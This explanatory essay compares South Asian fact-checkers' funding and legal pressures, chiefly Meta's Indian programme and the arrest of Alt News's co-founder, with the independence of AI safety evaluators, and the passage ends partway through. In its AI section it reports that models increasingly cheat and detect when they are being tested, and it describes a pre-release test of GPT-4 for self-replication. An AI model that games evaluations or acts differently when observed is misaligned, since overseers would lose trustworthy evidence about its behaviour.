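# What South Asian fact-checkers can teach about funding and protecting independent AI safety evaluators

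## What fact-checkers and AI evaluators do, and what independence requires

A fact-checker is an organisation that tests public claims, such as politicians' statements, viral videos and health rumours, against evidence and publishes a reasoned verdict. The *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries on 1 June 2026, up from about 180 at the end of 2016.

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or safety practices and reports what it finds. Most of this work concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory and have evaluators conduct them, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

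Fact-checkers and AI evaluators both judge institutions far richer than themselves, and often depend on money from those same institutions or from a few donors. South Asian fact-checkers have worked for years under governments that can prosecute them and alongside platforms that pay them. AI evaluators are newer to such arrangements. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts persist about the science and the field's independence. Evaluators may therefore have something to learn from fact-checkers. But the analogy may fail, because a forwarded video and an unreleased AI model are very different things to examine. A safeguard that works for one may be useless for the other, so each comparison needs its own test.

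Independence here means the freedom to choose what to examine, how to examine it and what to publish, without needing approval from the funder or whoever is being examined. An organisation can therefore take a company's money and stay independent, but refusing the money does not make it independent if the company decides what it may see.

### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose a video spreads on WhatsApp in Bangladesh with a caption claiming that police fired on a crowd in Dhaka the day before. The steps below follow *The commitments of the Code of Principles* from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checkers and gives them grants. The IFCN is based at the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school.

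An editor first decides whether the clip is worth checking, based mainly on how far it has spread and how much it matters. A reporter then tries to ask whoever posted it for evidence. Fact-checkers may skip this step if it would put them in danger, and they can proceed without a reply. The reporter looks for an older copy of the footage, compares the shopfronts with street photographs, and asks hospitals and the police for their records. Signatories of the Code use primary sources where suitable ones exist, and check each key element of a claim against more than one named source unless only one is relevant. The fact-checkers then publish the evidence for and against the caption, with links to the sources so that readers can repeat the work. They also give a verdict, which might be "false" because the footage is six years old and comes from another country. If the verdict is wrong, they correct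 it openly.

Fact-checkers can do nearly all of this without anyone's permission. The claim is already public, which is why they check it. They need salaries, records, somewhere to publish, and reasonable confidence that nobody will arrest their reporters. Some also belong to a platform programme, a contract under which a social media company pays them to rate posts on its service. Once they submit a rating, the platform decides what happens to the post under its own policies (Orsek and Ozsoy, 2020, *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020*).

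### From model access to a report

Before an AI model is released, outside evaluators can test it only if the developer gives them access, because the model normally exists only on machines the developer controls.

The testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 is an old, simple example. OpenAI gave preliminary versions of the model to a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The team later became METR, now one of the best-known AI evaluators. The testers wanted to know whether GPT-4 could survive on its own by acquiring resources and copying itself to new machines. Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview about the work, describes the threshold as whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted. The team connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code and plan its next step, gave it parts of the larger task, and watched where it failed. It failed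 often enough that the team judged it ineffective at replicating itself, and OpenAI included the finding in the safety document published with the model. However, the testers had not been able to retrain the model for the task, and OpenAI chose not to give them the final version before launch, so their result described a slightly different system from the one the public received.

Evaluators now ask many more questions than this one, and CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* explains the main types of test and their weaknesses to policymakers. Evaluators' working conditions have not kept up. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they often share a single connection with other testers, run into its usage caps, and in some cases get days instead of weeks before a release. Tests of security skills use so much computing power that they are becoming prohibitively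 expensive. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models also cheat more and increasingly detect when they are being tested, so testers have to work out how a model would behave unobserved. Fact-checkers don't have this problem, since a doctored video stays the same whether or not anyone is checking it. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told TIME several years ago that METR would probably become less sure of its assessments as models improved.

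The last step is the report. The developer may have a say in this too, because evaluators often sign a confidentiality agreement before they see any confidential information.

### Money, access, permission to publish and legal safety

Both accounts turn on things that other people supply and can take back. Four of them matter most.

| What others can withdraw | Who can withdraw it from a fact-checker | Who can withdraw it from an AI evaluator |
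|---|---|---|
| Money | Platforms, foreign governments, foundations, readers | Foundations and other donors, governments, developers that pay for tests |
| Access | Governments that hold records, platforms that hold data | The developer of the model |
| Permission to publish | Nobody beforehand, as a rule; courts and governments afterwards | The developer, by contract |
| Legal safety | Police, officials, anyone able to sue | The developer, through its terms of use or a lawsuit; governments |

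Of the things independence requires, money is the one whose loss is easiest to see. Logically Facts, a fact-checker based in Ireland, stopped publishing in 2025 after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok, as Ryan reported. An AI evaluator that loses its main donor or client is in much the same position, and the analogy between fact-checkers and evaluators is closest here.

The comparison is weakest on access. A ministry can withhold statistics from a fact-checker, but it cannot take back a speech the minister has already given. An AI developer can end an evaluation by closing the evaluator's account, or narrow it without saying so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but many AI safety researchers thought the pilot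 that followed in November 2026 fell far short of that. The pilot is a form of embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff.

Fact-checkers and AI evaluators face limits on publishing at different stages. A fact-checker publishes an article on its own website and deals with any takedown order afterward. An AI evaluator may have signed a contract that gives a company a redaction right, the power to remove specified kinds of information from a report before publication. An evaluator that ignored the contract might publish one report but lose access to the company's next model.

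Fact-checkers have worried about legal safety for longer than AI evaluators have. In June 2024 Poynter (2024) published a joint statement by 130 fact-checking organisations in 80 countries about legal challenges, online threats and targeted harassment. AI evaluators face legal risk from testing itself, since a good test may involve provoking a model into conduct that the developer's terms forbid. Some researchers therefore want a safe harbour, a promise or law protecting good-faith research within set rules from lawsuits, prosecution or loss of access.

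It also matters how many of the four one party controls. A South Asian fact-checker typically faces a platform with power over its income and a government with power over its liberty, and the two do not always want the same thing. A frontier developer that pays its evaluator can control all four.

### The IFCN Code of Principles

Fact-checkers' main collective answer to doubts about their independence is the Code. Thirty-five organisations in 27 countries signed it when the IFCN launched it in 2016. That December, Facebook announced that it would rely on the Code for its fact-checking programme, and from then on certification affected fact-checkers' income. The IFCN added outside assessors in January 2017. A revision that took effect in 2020 almost tripled the number of criteria, to 31. Poynter reported that the signatories had approved it by an overwhelming majority.

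Much of the Code requires disclosure. An independent signatory must state its legal form on its website and list every source that supplied 5% or more of its revenue in the previous financial year. It must also explain who holds editorial control, give the professional background of the people who shape its output, and publish its methods and corrections policy. A fact-checking unit inside a larger media house provides an ownership statement instead of the funding list. The Code bars funders from influencing conclusions. The IFCN will not certify an organisation whose editorial work a state, party or politician controls, but it may accept one that takes public money if the assessor finds a clear separation.

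The assessor is usually a journalism professor, researcher or media consultant who knows the applicant's country. The assessor sends a recommendation to the IFCN's advisory board, where only members from certified fact-checkers vote on applications. In 2020, according to Orsek and Ozsoy, an applicant needed six votes, and an assessment cost $350, of which the applicant paid $200 and the IFCN the rest. IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement* lists two Indians among the voting members, Bharat Gupta of Vishvas News and Govindraj Ethiraj of Factchecker.in. These members know the work, but they may be voting on rivals for the same grants and platform contracts.

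In 2024 the IFCN reviewed 226 applications, 165 of them renewals, and certified only 116 organisations, according to the 2025 Poynter article *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*. That brought the total to 182 signatories. The IFCN now reviews signatories every two years once they have renewed successfully five times.

The IFCN's own documents show the Code's limits. The IFCN does not rule on complaints about individual fact-checks on platforms, or on disputes between fact-checkers and the publishers they rate. Between April and December 2020 it received 167 complaints about 11 signatories and judged 14 fit to pass to assessors. One complainant had sent a very large number about a single organisation. An applicant must be legally registered, so a government can keep a critic out by refusing registration. The criteria also do not cap the share of income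 that one funder may provide, so a fact-checker funded entirely by one platform can comply in full by disclosing this.

Publishing funding details also carries risks. In 2020 the board excused one applicant from the funding page because the disclosure could have endangered its staff. *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026), a statement by the European network of fact-checkers (EFCSN), describes how several Albanian media outlets recently used the published accounts of Faktoje, a fact-checker that the IFCN certified in 2020, to question its funding and independence. Faktoje connects the campaign with its work for Meta and its recent checks of false stories about protesters. The EFCSN is speaking for its own member, and the outlets would no doubt describe the events differently. Still, Faktoje's accounts were public because good practice required it, and the network could offer little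 beyond solidarity and an appeal to funders to support Faktoje publicly. AI evaluators, who have a newer standard called AEF-1, have faced similar criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

The IFCN, which certifies fact-checkers, has itself taken money since 2015 from Google, Meta, the US State Department and several foundations, all of which it lists. It cannot sign its own Code because it publishes no fact-checks.

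### Fact-checkers' finances and pressures in 2025

The best figures on how exposed fact-checkers are come from the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). In February 2026, the IFCN surveyed all its signatories about 2025. Of these, 141 organisations in 71 countries (77.5%) replied, and 137 answered most of the questions.

Only 22.6% of the organizations called themselves financially sustainable. Another 67.2% chose "vulnerable", which covered short grant cycles, thin reserves or reliance on one funder, and 8.8% were in crisis, meaning they might close within six months or were having trouble meeting payroll. Most were small: 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time staff, and 74.5% had budgets under $500,000.

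One source supplied at least half of all income for 56.9% of organisations, and three quarters or more for 34.3%. The 56.9% figure is the nearest available measure of single-funder dependence, but it may be somewhat too high, since a respondent with several grants could have counted "grants" as one source. Among the 85 organisations that answered a separate question about Meta's programme, 37.7% drew more than half their revenue from it.

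| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue share from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Average revenue share from Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average revenue share from TikTok's programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Organisations that cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Organisations facing legal action over their journalism | 16.4% | 20.4% |
| Organisations facing pressure, restrictions or interference from government | not asked | 29.2% |
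| Organisations facing harassment or threats | 78% | 65% |

The average revenue shares for 2025 add up to about 128% across all sources, probably because some organisations left lines blank and the averages exclude the blanks. The shares therefore cannot be read as parts of one total, but the direction of change is clearer than the levels. Meta's share fell by 11 percentage points in the year after the company announced the end of its American programme, while the share from grants hardly changed. The IFCN also says the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, hurt media budgets in Asia and elsewhere. The IFCN itself had given some support to 53.3% of respondents, so it both certifies and funds many of them.

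All of this is self-reported, and it excludes projects that had already closed. Ryan counted more than 30 fact-checking projects that stopped posting in 2025 and 10 that began. A survey of signatories the following February would miss most of those that stopped, so the percentages probably understate how bad the year was.

These figures are also worldwide, and the IFCN does not break them down by region. The closest substitute is Ryan's census, which lists more than 80 projects in countries that Reporters Without Borders judges particularly dangerous for journalists, including about two dozen in India and several in Bangladesh. But the census counts organisations and does not cover their finances. An Indian or Nepali fact-checker may be much better or much worse off than the average signatory, and only its own accounts can show which.

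## Meta's payments to Indian fact-checkers

In December 2016, Meta began paying outside fact-checkers to rate posts on its platforms. India came to have more organisations in the programme than any other country. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States, and a year later it reportedly cut the fees it pays its Indian partners by a third to a half. A cut of that size can force a fact-checker to close if most of its income comes from Meta.

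### From a viral post to a rating

A fact-checker must be certified by the IFCN or, in Europe, the EFCSN before it can apply to join the programme. In *With Meta Pulling the Plug, are Indian Fact-Checkers at Risk?*, Kaur (2025), who assesses Indian applicants for the IFCN, put the number of certified Indian fact-checkers at 17, though some certificates may have lapsed. Meta had about a dozen Indian partners.

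A hypothetical public Facebook post in Telugu shows water rushing through a town and claims that a dam burst that morning. Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes how Meta handles such posts outside the United States. Its software looks for signs that a post is false, such as users flagging it or commenting that they don't believe it, and sends likely cases to fact-checking partners. Partners can also choose posts themselves. Meta may move the post lower in people's feeds before anyone has checked it.

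A partner checks the post and finds that the footage is real but shows a different town three years earlier. The partner publishes an article and gives the post one of six ratings. Meta wrote the rating definitions but does not change the ratings partners give, according to its *Content ratings fact-checkers use*.

| Rating | What it covers | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| False | Claims with no basis in fact, including real footage of an unrelated event | Adds a notice, sharply reduces distribution, bars the content from ads and recommendations |
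| Altered | Media edited or generated in a misleading way | The same as for "false" |
| Partly false | Some errors, or a mix of true and false claims | Adds a notice, reduces distribution less, bars the content from ads and recommendations |
| Missing context | Content that implies a false claim without stating it | Adds a notice, bars the content from ads and recommendations |
| Satire | Irony that a reasonable user might take literally | Attaches the article on Facebook, with no warning label |
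| True | Nothing inaccurate or misleading | The same as for "satire" |

Once a partner rates the flood post "false", Meta's software searches for copies and treats them the same way. It generally leaves alone posts that make the same claim in other words, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true. If an account keeps posting false or altered content, Meta pushes all its posts down for 90 days, and pages can't advertise or earn money during that time. Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* also states that the company doesn't remove a post just because a partner has rated it.

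Partners cannot see all the effects of their ratings. In January 2026, Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported that Meta had not disclosed exactly how a "false" rating lowers a post's distribution. Partners also cannot rate private content. At a fact-checking conference in 2024, the Croatian fact-checker Ana Brakus objected that some closed groups have tens of thousands of members and are used to organise harassment of fact-checkers. A Meta manager replied that the company excluded private content to protect privacy.

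Meta pays for fact-check articles that partners link to specific posts on its platforms, according to Dhaka Tribune's *How Meta's fact-checking program works* (2025). A partner that checks a claim from a television debate therefore needs a matching post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads before it can charge Meta for the work. The contracts are mostly not public.

### Speech that partners may not rate

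According to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, the programme excludes politicians' speech, even when it is false. It also excludes opinion, although an opinion based on false information may still qualify for a rating.

Meta's definition of a politician, which Snopes (2022) reproduced, covered candidates, current office holders, many of their cabinet appointees, and parties and their leaders. Poynter (2022) reported that the exemption from rating also covers photos and videos that a politician or campaign has clearly labelled as its own, but that it excludes former candidates and officials. Meta has since widened "cabinet appointees" to senior appointees such as the heads of government agencies. Under special rules for clips of politicians, partners can rate a video as altered if someone has cut a word to reverse its meaning, but they cannot use "missing context" for an unaltered clip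 that misrepresents what a politician meant.

Meta gave two reasons for the rule. It argued that political speech is already the most scrutinised speech, "especially in mature democracies with a free press". It also argued that limiting such speech would leave people less informed about their representatives and make the representatives less accountable. The second reason has some merit. If Meta hid an opposition leader's speeches during an election, many voters would object even if the speeches were false. But Meta could attach an article to a politician's post without reducing its reach, as it already does for satire.

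The first reason fits India poorly. Reporters Without Borders judges the country particularly dangerous for journalists, so Meta cannot assume that the press will provide the scrutiny. Kaur goes further, writing that Meta tends not to upset local governments and leaves political content in India "well alone". She offers no data for this, and the formal exemption would produce much the same result even if Meta did not specially favour Indian politicians.

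The definition also causes problems in borderline cases. *When politicians make claims, we are journalists* (Gonzalez, Mota and Stremlau, 2026) reports a European fact-checker's complaint that a person could run for a local council and then lie freely. After complaints, Meta let that fact-checker's organisation rate people who had never held office, at least until an election was called. India elects about three million people to village and district councils. Meta has asked partners to use their own judgement about part-time officials, which leaves an Indian partner to decide whether the head of a village council counts as a politician.

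### The Indian partners and their income

According to Meta's *Expanding Our Third-Party Fact Checking Program in India* (2022), the company had 11 Indian partners covering 15 regional languages when NewsMeter, which focuses on India's southern states, joined in July 2022. The news agency PTI later became the twelfth, as Storyboard18's *Meta boosts India fact-checking programme with PTI partnership* reported. Other partners have included the news site The Quint and two specialist fact-checkers, BOOM and Factly. Alt News, one of the best-known Indian fact-checkers, never tried to join.

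The best figure for an Indian partner's dependence comes from Factly, whose founder, Rakesh Dubbudu, told a conference panel in June 2024 that platform partnerships supplied 70% of its revenue (Poynter, 2024). He meant platforms in general, so Meta's share may have been lower. European organisations gave similar figures at the conference. Two linked Italian fact-checkers said platforms supplied 60 to 65% of their revenue. Polígrafo, in Portugal, had drawn 85% of its revenue from platforms in 2023, expected 50 to 60% in 2024 and hoped to reduce the share to 30%.

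Some Indian outlets present themselves as much less dependent on Meta. Kaur reports that several now say hardly 10% of their work comes from Meta's dashboard, the tool partners use to find and rate posts. But a fact-checker could spend a tenth of its time on Meta's posts and still earn most of its money from them. Kaur expects that most of these outlets would probably stop if the programme ended. They would lose readers as well as fees. "Who will read a random fact-checked story?" one Indian fact-checker asked her. A notice on a viral post brings a fact-check to people who would never visit the fact-checker's website.

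BOOM has dealt with the risk by staying small and seeking other revenue. Its managing editor, Jency Jacob, told a panel in Taipei in May 2025 that it had started newsletters and media-literacy workshops to bring in money before Meta's American withdrawal. He did not say what share of BOOM's revenue they provide, so it is hard to tell how far they have reduced its dependence on Meta. Bui's *Foresee a post-Meta era for fact-checkers in Asia* also reports Jacob's view that a small newsroom is freer to attack wrongdoing because funders have less influence over it. But he expected many small Indian organisations to close if Meta left.

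An invented example shows how quickly that could happen. An outlet earns and spends 1 million rupees a month, and 700,000 of its income comes from a platform. It has 3 million rupees in the bank, enough for three months with no income. In the table, the outlet neither cuts costs nor finds new money.

| Illustrative case | Income lost each month (rupees) | Months until reserves run out |
|---|---|---|
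| 70% platform income, contract ends | 700,000 | 4.3 |
| 70% platform income, fee halved | 350,000 | 8.6 |
| 70% platform income, fee cut by a third | 233,000 | 12.9 |
| 30% platform income, contract ends | 300,000 | 10.0 |

The reserves last longer than three months because the other income continues. With a month's notice, the outlet in the first row runs out of money a little over five months after the letter. If it cuts its spending by 40%, to 600,000 rupees, after the first unpaid month, it lasts almost nine months without the platform's money, ignoring severance pay, but it still runs a deficit. To keep its original budget, it would have to more than triple its other income.

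The last row shows that diversification gives an outlet more time to replace the contract. With the same savings, an outlet that has reached Polígrafo's target of 30% has more than twice as long as one at Factly's 70%. A large media company such as PTI can also choose to cover its fact-checking unit's costs for a while, but a specialist fact-checker usually has no parent company.

### Meta's withdrawal from the United States

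On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Meta would "get rid of" its fact-checkers, starting with the United States. He said they had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created. He presented the change as a return to free expression after an election that he called a cultural tipping point. Meta would replace the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system borrowed from X in which users write corrections that appear once people with differing views endorse them.

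*The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, a commentary by Watt and colleagues, argues that Meta was giving up its fact-checking programme in exchange for political favour, because Zuckerberg had business interests to protect from a new administration. It points to the race for American AI investment and to earlier threats against Zuckerberg by Donald Trump, who said the decision was probably a response to them. Kaur adds that Meta had just replaced its head of global affairs with Joel Kaplan, a prominent Republican, and that Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

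Meta's own data also cast some doubt on the charge of bias. Meta reported to the European Union that it had demoted almost 13.9 million pieces of content there after fact-checkers rated them. It reversed 1,849 of those demotions, about 0.01%, the lowest rate for any kind of demoted content. This suggests that few ratings failed on appeal. It is much weaker evidence about bias, since a fact-checker could rate every post correctly and still choose mostly posts from one side. The figures also cover only the EU, and Meta has published nothing comparable for the United States. Still, Zuckerberg offered no evidence for his accusation. In April 2025, three months after the video, a Meta policy director told Philippine legislators that outside fact-checkers were best placed to judge whether information was true.

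There is some evidence that Meta's programme worked. A researcher at Sciences Po in Paris spent 18 months as a fact-checker with the French news agency AFP and collected data on 944 false stories. Her or his team compared stories that AFP had checked with similar ones it had not, and found that the programme could reduce the reach of false posts. Indicator reported that part of the drop may have come from users rather than from Meta's demotions. The two groups of stories may also have differed in other ways, because AFP skipped some for lack of conclusive evidence. Indicator's writer disclosed that he had helped to start Meta's programme when he directed the IFCN.

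The hostility in Washington later extended to individual fact-checkers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the State Department had sent a cable about H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreign workers and which go mostly to Indians. The department instructed consular officers to check applicants' work histories for jobs in fields such as fact-checking and content moderation, and to seek a refusal if they found that an applicant had taken part in censoring protected speech in the United States. This did not bar everyone who had worked as a fact-checker. But Zuckerberg and Trump's allies had both described fact-checking as censorship, so an Indian who had rated posts for Meta could not be sure that a consular officer would disagree.

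### Indian contracts since January 2025

On the day of Zuckerberg's video, Meta emailed its Indian partners to say that their 2025 contracts would stand. This assurance was worth little because, as Hindustan Times pointed out, Meta could end the contracts with one month's notice. One fact-checker noted in Hindustan Times' *Factcheckers face a limbo after Meta's policy shift* that American partners had contracts until December 2025 or January 2026 but were going to lose them in March. A journalist at The Quint who had lain awake worrying told Columbia Journalism Review that losing the funding might force them to change careers. The Quint joined dozens of other partners in an open letter asking Meta to reconsider.

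The Indian contracts continued through the year. In January 2026 a Meta spokesperson told Indicator that the programme still operated outside the United States. Indicator also confirmed that Meta had renewed many foreign contracts to the end of 2026, often for significantly less money. A month later, The Hindu's *Meta to cut pay outs to fact-checking partners in India* (2026) cited two people who knew of the talks as saying that Meta had cut fees in India by between a third and a half for the next six months. One of them thought smaller organisations might have to lay off staff. Meta did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

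So the programme very probably still runs in India in December 2026, at lower fees than before. The evidence is indirect, because The Hindu's report covered only roughly the first half of the year, and Indicator did not say which countries' contracts Meta had renewed. The programme's future in 2027 is uncertain.

Meta's plans elsewhere give its Indian fact-checking partners reason to worry. On 9 September 2026 it announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Meta said it hoped the notes would make the fact-checking programme unnecessary, but did not say when, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work and cannot replace it. Meta has said that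 it wants to take the system worldwide.

Evidence from the United States suggests that Community Notes would miss much of what Meta's Indian partners now rate. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% of the X posts that AFP had checked. Meta responded that it now labels twice as many posts a day in the United States as it did under the old programme, and that its system is still young. Both the low percentage and Meta's count may be right, since users can write many notes on posts that fact-checkers would not have chosen. The gap could be wider in India. Jacob told the Taipei panel that more people are willing to write notes on English posts, which makes false claims in regional languages less likely to be corrected. BOOM's own coverage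 is also limited, to three languages.

Relying on Meta had already hurt fact-checkers elsewhere in Asia. Dulamkhorloo Baatar, founder of the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, told the Taipei panel that local critics had seized on Zuckerberg's accusation of bias and that her organisation lost many followers at once. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reported that Meta was also the center's main source of revenue. A quiet withdrawal would have deprived Meta's partners only of money, but the accusation also damaged their reputations when they most needed to persuade other donors to support them.

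### Does platform money compromise fact-checkers?

Critics' stronger complaint is that Meta influences which subjects fact-checkers choose; they rarely accuse it of dictating verdicts. Meta suggests posts, pays for articles about posts and exempts politicians, so a partner that chooses its work for the income will check more viral hoaxes and fewer speeches. Kaur cites research which found that debunking viral posts has grown from a minor part of fact-checking to most of the work worldwide, and that commercial partnerships with platforms drove the change. The partnerships may not have been the only cause. One European organisation that had concentrated on politicians said it turned to social media after the war in Ukraine began, because false stories were spreading on the platforms.

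Partners respond that they can take Meta's money and still check whomever they like. Gonzalez and colleagues interviewed 20 fact-checkers in ten EU countries between April and July 2025. Several said they could refuse posts that Meta suggested and still checked politicians on their own websites, where Meta's rules do not apply. One said they had sometimes rated a borderline figure on Meta's platforms and had never been asked to take the rating down. In a small survey by the same team, more than 70% of the EU fact-checkers working in Meta's programme said their organisations checked politicians often or very often. The researchers warn against reading much into this result, which rests on at most 23 EU responses. One would also expect fact-checkers to say this about themselves. Some interviewees could not describe their dealings with platforms at all because they had signed non-disclosure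 agreements.

Meta's money may also pay for political fact-checking indirectly, by covering salaries and rent. Gonzalez and colleagues raise this possibility, and it would explain why partners with such restrictive contracts still check politicians. But the fees can subsidize political work only while they exceed the cost of the work Meta wants. A fact-checker whose fee has just fallen by half is likely to cut the unpaid political work first.

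*Defending fact-checking partnerships with platform companies* (Farkas and Bengtsson, 2026) examines how fact-checkers justify taking money from platforms. It draws on interviews conducted between November 2023 and March 2024 with people at 12 organisations in 12 European countries. All 12 had taken platform money since 2021, nine of them from Meta. The paper identifies seven defences. In four, the fact-checkers distanced themselves from something worse. They stressed their editorial independence from platforms, distinguished acceptable platforms from unacceptable ones, separated well-meaning platform staff from their employer's motives, and argued that government money would compromise them more. In the other three, they appealed to a larger purpose, arguing that the public would be worse off without fact-checks, that fighting disinformation takes broad alliances, and that partners can reform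 a platform from within.

These defences show how fact-checkers reason about the money, but they are not evidence that it has not influenced their judgement. Some also fit India better than others. The comparison with government money is probably stronger there, since Kaur describes a government that has been inclined to take control of fact-checking. Distinguishing between platforms is harder for an Indian fact-checker, who cannot have TikTok as a second paying partner for local work because India banned the app in 2020. The argument for reform from within looks weak even in Europe. One fact-checker told Gonzalez and colleagues that the Meta staff who dealt with partners did not make the decisions, and probably could not change anything even if they wanted to.

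Neither study interviewed anyone in India. EU law pushes large platforms to reduce the risks their services create, and a European code on disinformation includes a commitment to work with fact-checkers. Indian partners have no equivalent support if Meta decides to leave. Checking politicians outside the programme is also riskier where officials may retaliate, and Meta's contract includes no money to cover that risk. An Indian partner might avoid checking politicians for reasons that have little to do with Meta, and European interviews cannot show how often that happens.

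Meta's partners rate what users post, and Meta usually gains little from one verdict over another on, say, a flood video, so it has little reason to interfere. But a frontier developer that pays for an evaluation is having its own product judged, and an unfavourable report could delay a release or drive away customers. Meta's restraint over verdicts is therefore weak evidence that a developer would show the same restraint. Its treatment of politicians is a closer parallel, because those ratings could cause the company real trouble, and Meta kept its partners from rating politicians at all.

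## Alt News: reader donations and criminal cases in India

Alt News, which never tried to join Meta's programme, has relied mostly on donations from Indian readers since it launched in February 2017. No platform can cut its income by changing a contract, but reader funding did not protect it from the police. In June 2022 Delhi police arrested its co-founder, Mohammed Zubair, over a four-year-old joke on Twitter, and he spent 23 days in custody. The investigation soon extended to Alt News's donors. In a separate case from 2024, Zubair is accused of an offence that can carry life imprisonment.

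### Funding and accounts

Pravda Media Foundation, a non-profit company in Ahmedabad, runs Alt News. As a Section 8 company, the foundation cannot pay profits to its members. According to Alt News' *Transparency of funding*, donations and grants cover all salaries and other costs. Alt News says there that it accepts donations from individuals with an Indian bank account and refuses cash and foreign currency. The page lists one grant-maker, the Independent and Public-Spirited Media Foundation, an Indian funder of journalism that disclaims responsibility for anything Alt News publishes.

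Alt News' *Transparency of funding* (2018) gives figures only for the financial year 2017–18. Alt News received 300,000 rupees from Zindabad Trust that year. It spent 28.52% of the year's donations on salaries and 6.64% on other overheads, and carried the remaining 64.84% into the next year. At the same rate of spending, that money would have lasted about 22 months, much longer than most fact-checkers' reserves would. But the page does not give total income or the size of the foundation's grant, so readers cannot work out how much Alt News depended on either donor. The site's records show no change to the page since September 2018.

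The IFCN's Code would require fuller and more recent disclosure, but it does not bind Alt News, which sought certification for only one year, according to Kaur. On a donation page from about 2023, Alt News describes itself as "wholly dependent on our readers", which suggests that the grants had ended by then. Donors who want to claim a tax deduction must give their details to get a receipt, which creates a list of supporters that the police could request.

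### The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act

India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010 (FCRA) requires an Indian organisation to register with the central government, or get its permission for a particular gift, before accepting donations from a foreign source. The Act bars some recipients altogether, including political parties and newspaper publishers. Accepting money in breach of it can lead to up to five years in prison.

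Whether a gift counts as foreign depends more on the donor's citizenship than on where the donor lives. Money that an Indian citizen working in Dubai sends from her savings through an ordinary bank is not foreign, but the same amount from a German living in Delhi is. A website that collects thousands of small gifts cannot check each donor's citizenship, so it has to rely on its payment company to block foreign cards and accounts. Alt News is not registered under the Act and says that it therefore accepts no money from abroad.

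The Act gives the government some control over the income of organisations that check its claims. A foreign foundation cannot freely fund an Indian fact-checker whose local donors have become afraid to give. But the Act does not cover payment for services in the ordinary course of business, so Indian fact-checkers can probably accept Meta's fees more easily than a foreign grant.

### The 2018 post and the arrest

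In 2018 Zubair posted a still from a 1983 Hindi film showing a sign changed from "Honeymoon Hotel" to "Hanuman Hotel", after a Hindu god. An anonymous Twitter user complained that the post hurt Hindu sentiments, according to Scroll's *Delhi HC closes Mohammed Zubair's plea to release seized devices*. On 20 June 2022 Delhi police registered a first information report (FIR), the document that opens a criminal investigation in India. It called his words and the picture "highly provocative", according to JURIST's *India court denies bail to journalist arrested over 2018 tweet* (2022). The alleged offences included promoting enmity between religious groups and deliberately insulting a religion.

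According to the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Mohammed Zubair Versus State of NCT of Delhi* (2022), police arrested Zubair on 27 June. Magistrates let them hold him for questioning for one day and then for four more, during which they searched his home in Bangalore. On 2 July a magistrate refused him bail and sent him to jail for 14 days.

The police told the court that they needed the laptop and phone Zubair had used, and wanted to question him about other posts and a wider conspiracy, "if any". They listed seven more posts, one of which appears to mock claims that ancient Indians invented the computer. They also claimed Zubair had told them that, to become popular, he posted material that stirred religious feeling. In the Delhi High Court, the government's Solicitor General argued that the police were not partisan, that an FIR only begins an inquiry, and that the case concerned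 more than one tweet. Zubair's lawyer, Vrinda Grover, replied that giving the state his devices would violate his privacy, Bar and Bench reported.

Judge Devender Kumar Jangala heard Zubair's next request for bail on 14 July and asked why police had not taken a statement from the "victim". When the prosecutor pointed to tweets and retweets, the judge replied that the court followed the code of criminal procedure, according to Newslaundry's *'We don't go by tweets'* (2022). He granted bail the next day.

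Zubair stayed in jail because police in the neighbouring state of Uttar Pradesh had seven more FIRs against him, four from 2021 and three from June and July 2022. One listed rioting among the offences. DW's *Indian court orders release of Muslim journalist* (2022) reported that, in a case separate from the one over the film post, police charged him for using the word "hatemongers" to describe Hindu monks who had made inflammatory comments about Muslims.

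A prisoner who gets bail in one case stays in jail if a court has ordered him held in another. The Supreme Court gave Zubair interim bail in a case from Sitapur district on 8 July, but on 11 July a court in Lakhimpur sent him to jail over an FIR from the previous September. On 13 July a court in Hathras did the same over an FIR that was nine days old.

### The donors' data

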